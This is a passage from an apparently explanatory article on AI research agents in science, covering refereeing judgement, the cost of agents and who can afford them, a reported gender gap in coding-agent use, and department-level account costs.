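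Alexis Akira Toda of Emory University found that in economic theory, AI makes it easier to check a suspected flaw but cannot yet reliably replace the judgement needed to find it. Referees also decide whether a result is interesting enough to publish, and doubling the number of competent papers makes that decision harder.

### Who can afford the agents

Cheap analysis could help researchers who have never been able to afford assistants. Google DeepMind suggests that small teams and poorer countries could benefit most if agents become cost-effective enough. But it also expects laboratories to spend more on agents overall even as prices fall, because agents will take on longer and more complex tasks. Grants written before 2026 rarely include money for agents, and some junior scientists fear that their institutions will pay for computation instead of people.

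Gender differences in who uses agents could add to the inequality that money creates. The Decoder's *Anthropic study finds men use AI coding agents more* reports that in Anthropic's survey from early 2026, researchers with typically male names used coding agents more than twice as often as those with typically female names. The gap held within disciplines and career stages, although men and women used AI in general at fairly similar rates. If agents eventually lead to more papers, hiring committees that count papers would reward early adopters.

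Access is inexpensive for ordinary data analysis. At the rate in Anthropic's trial, accounts for a department of 20 would cost about $24,000 a year, less than the salary of a full-time research assistant at most American universities. Large searches can cost much more. The one that found the attack on HAWK used about $100,000 of computation, enough to pay for the department's accounts for four years.
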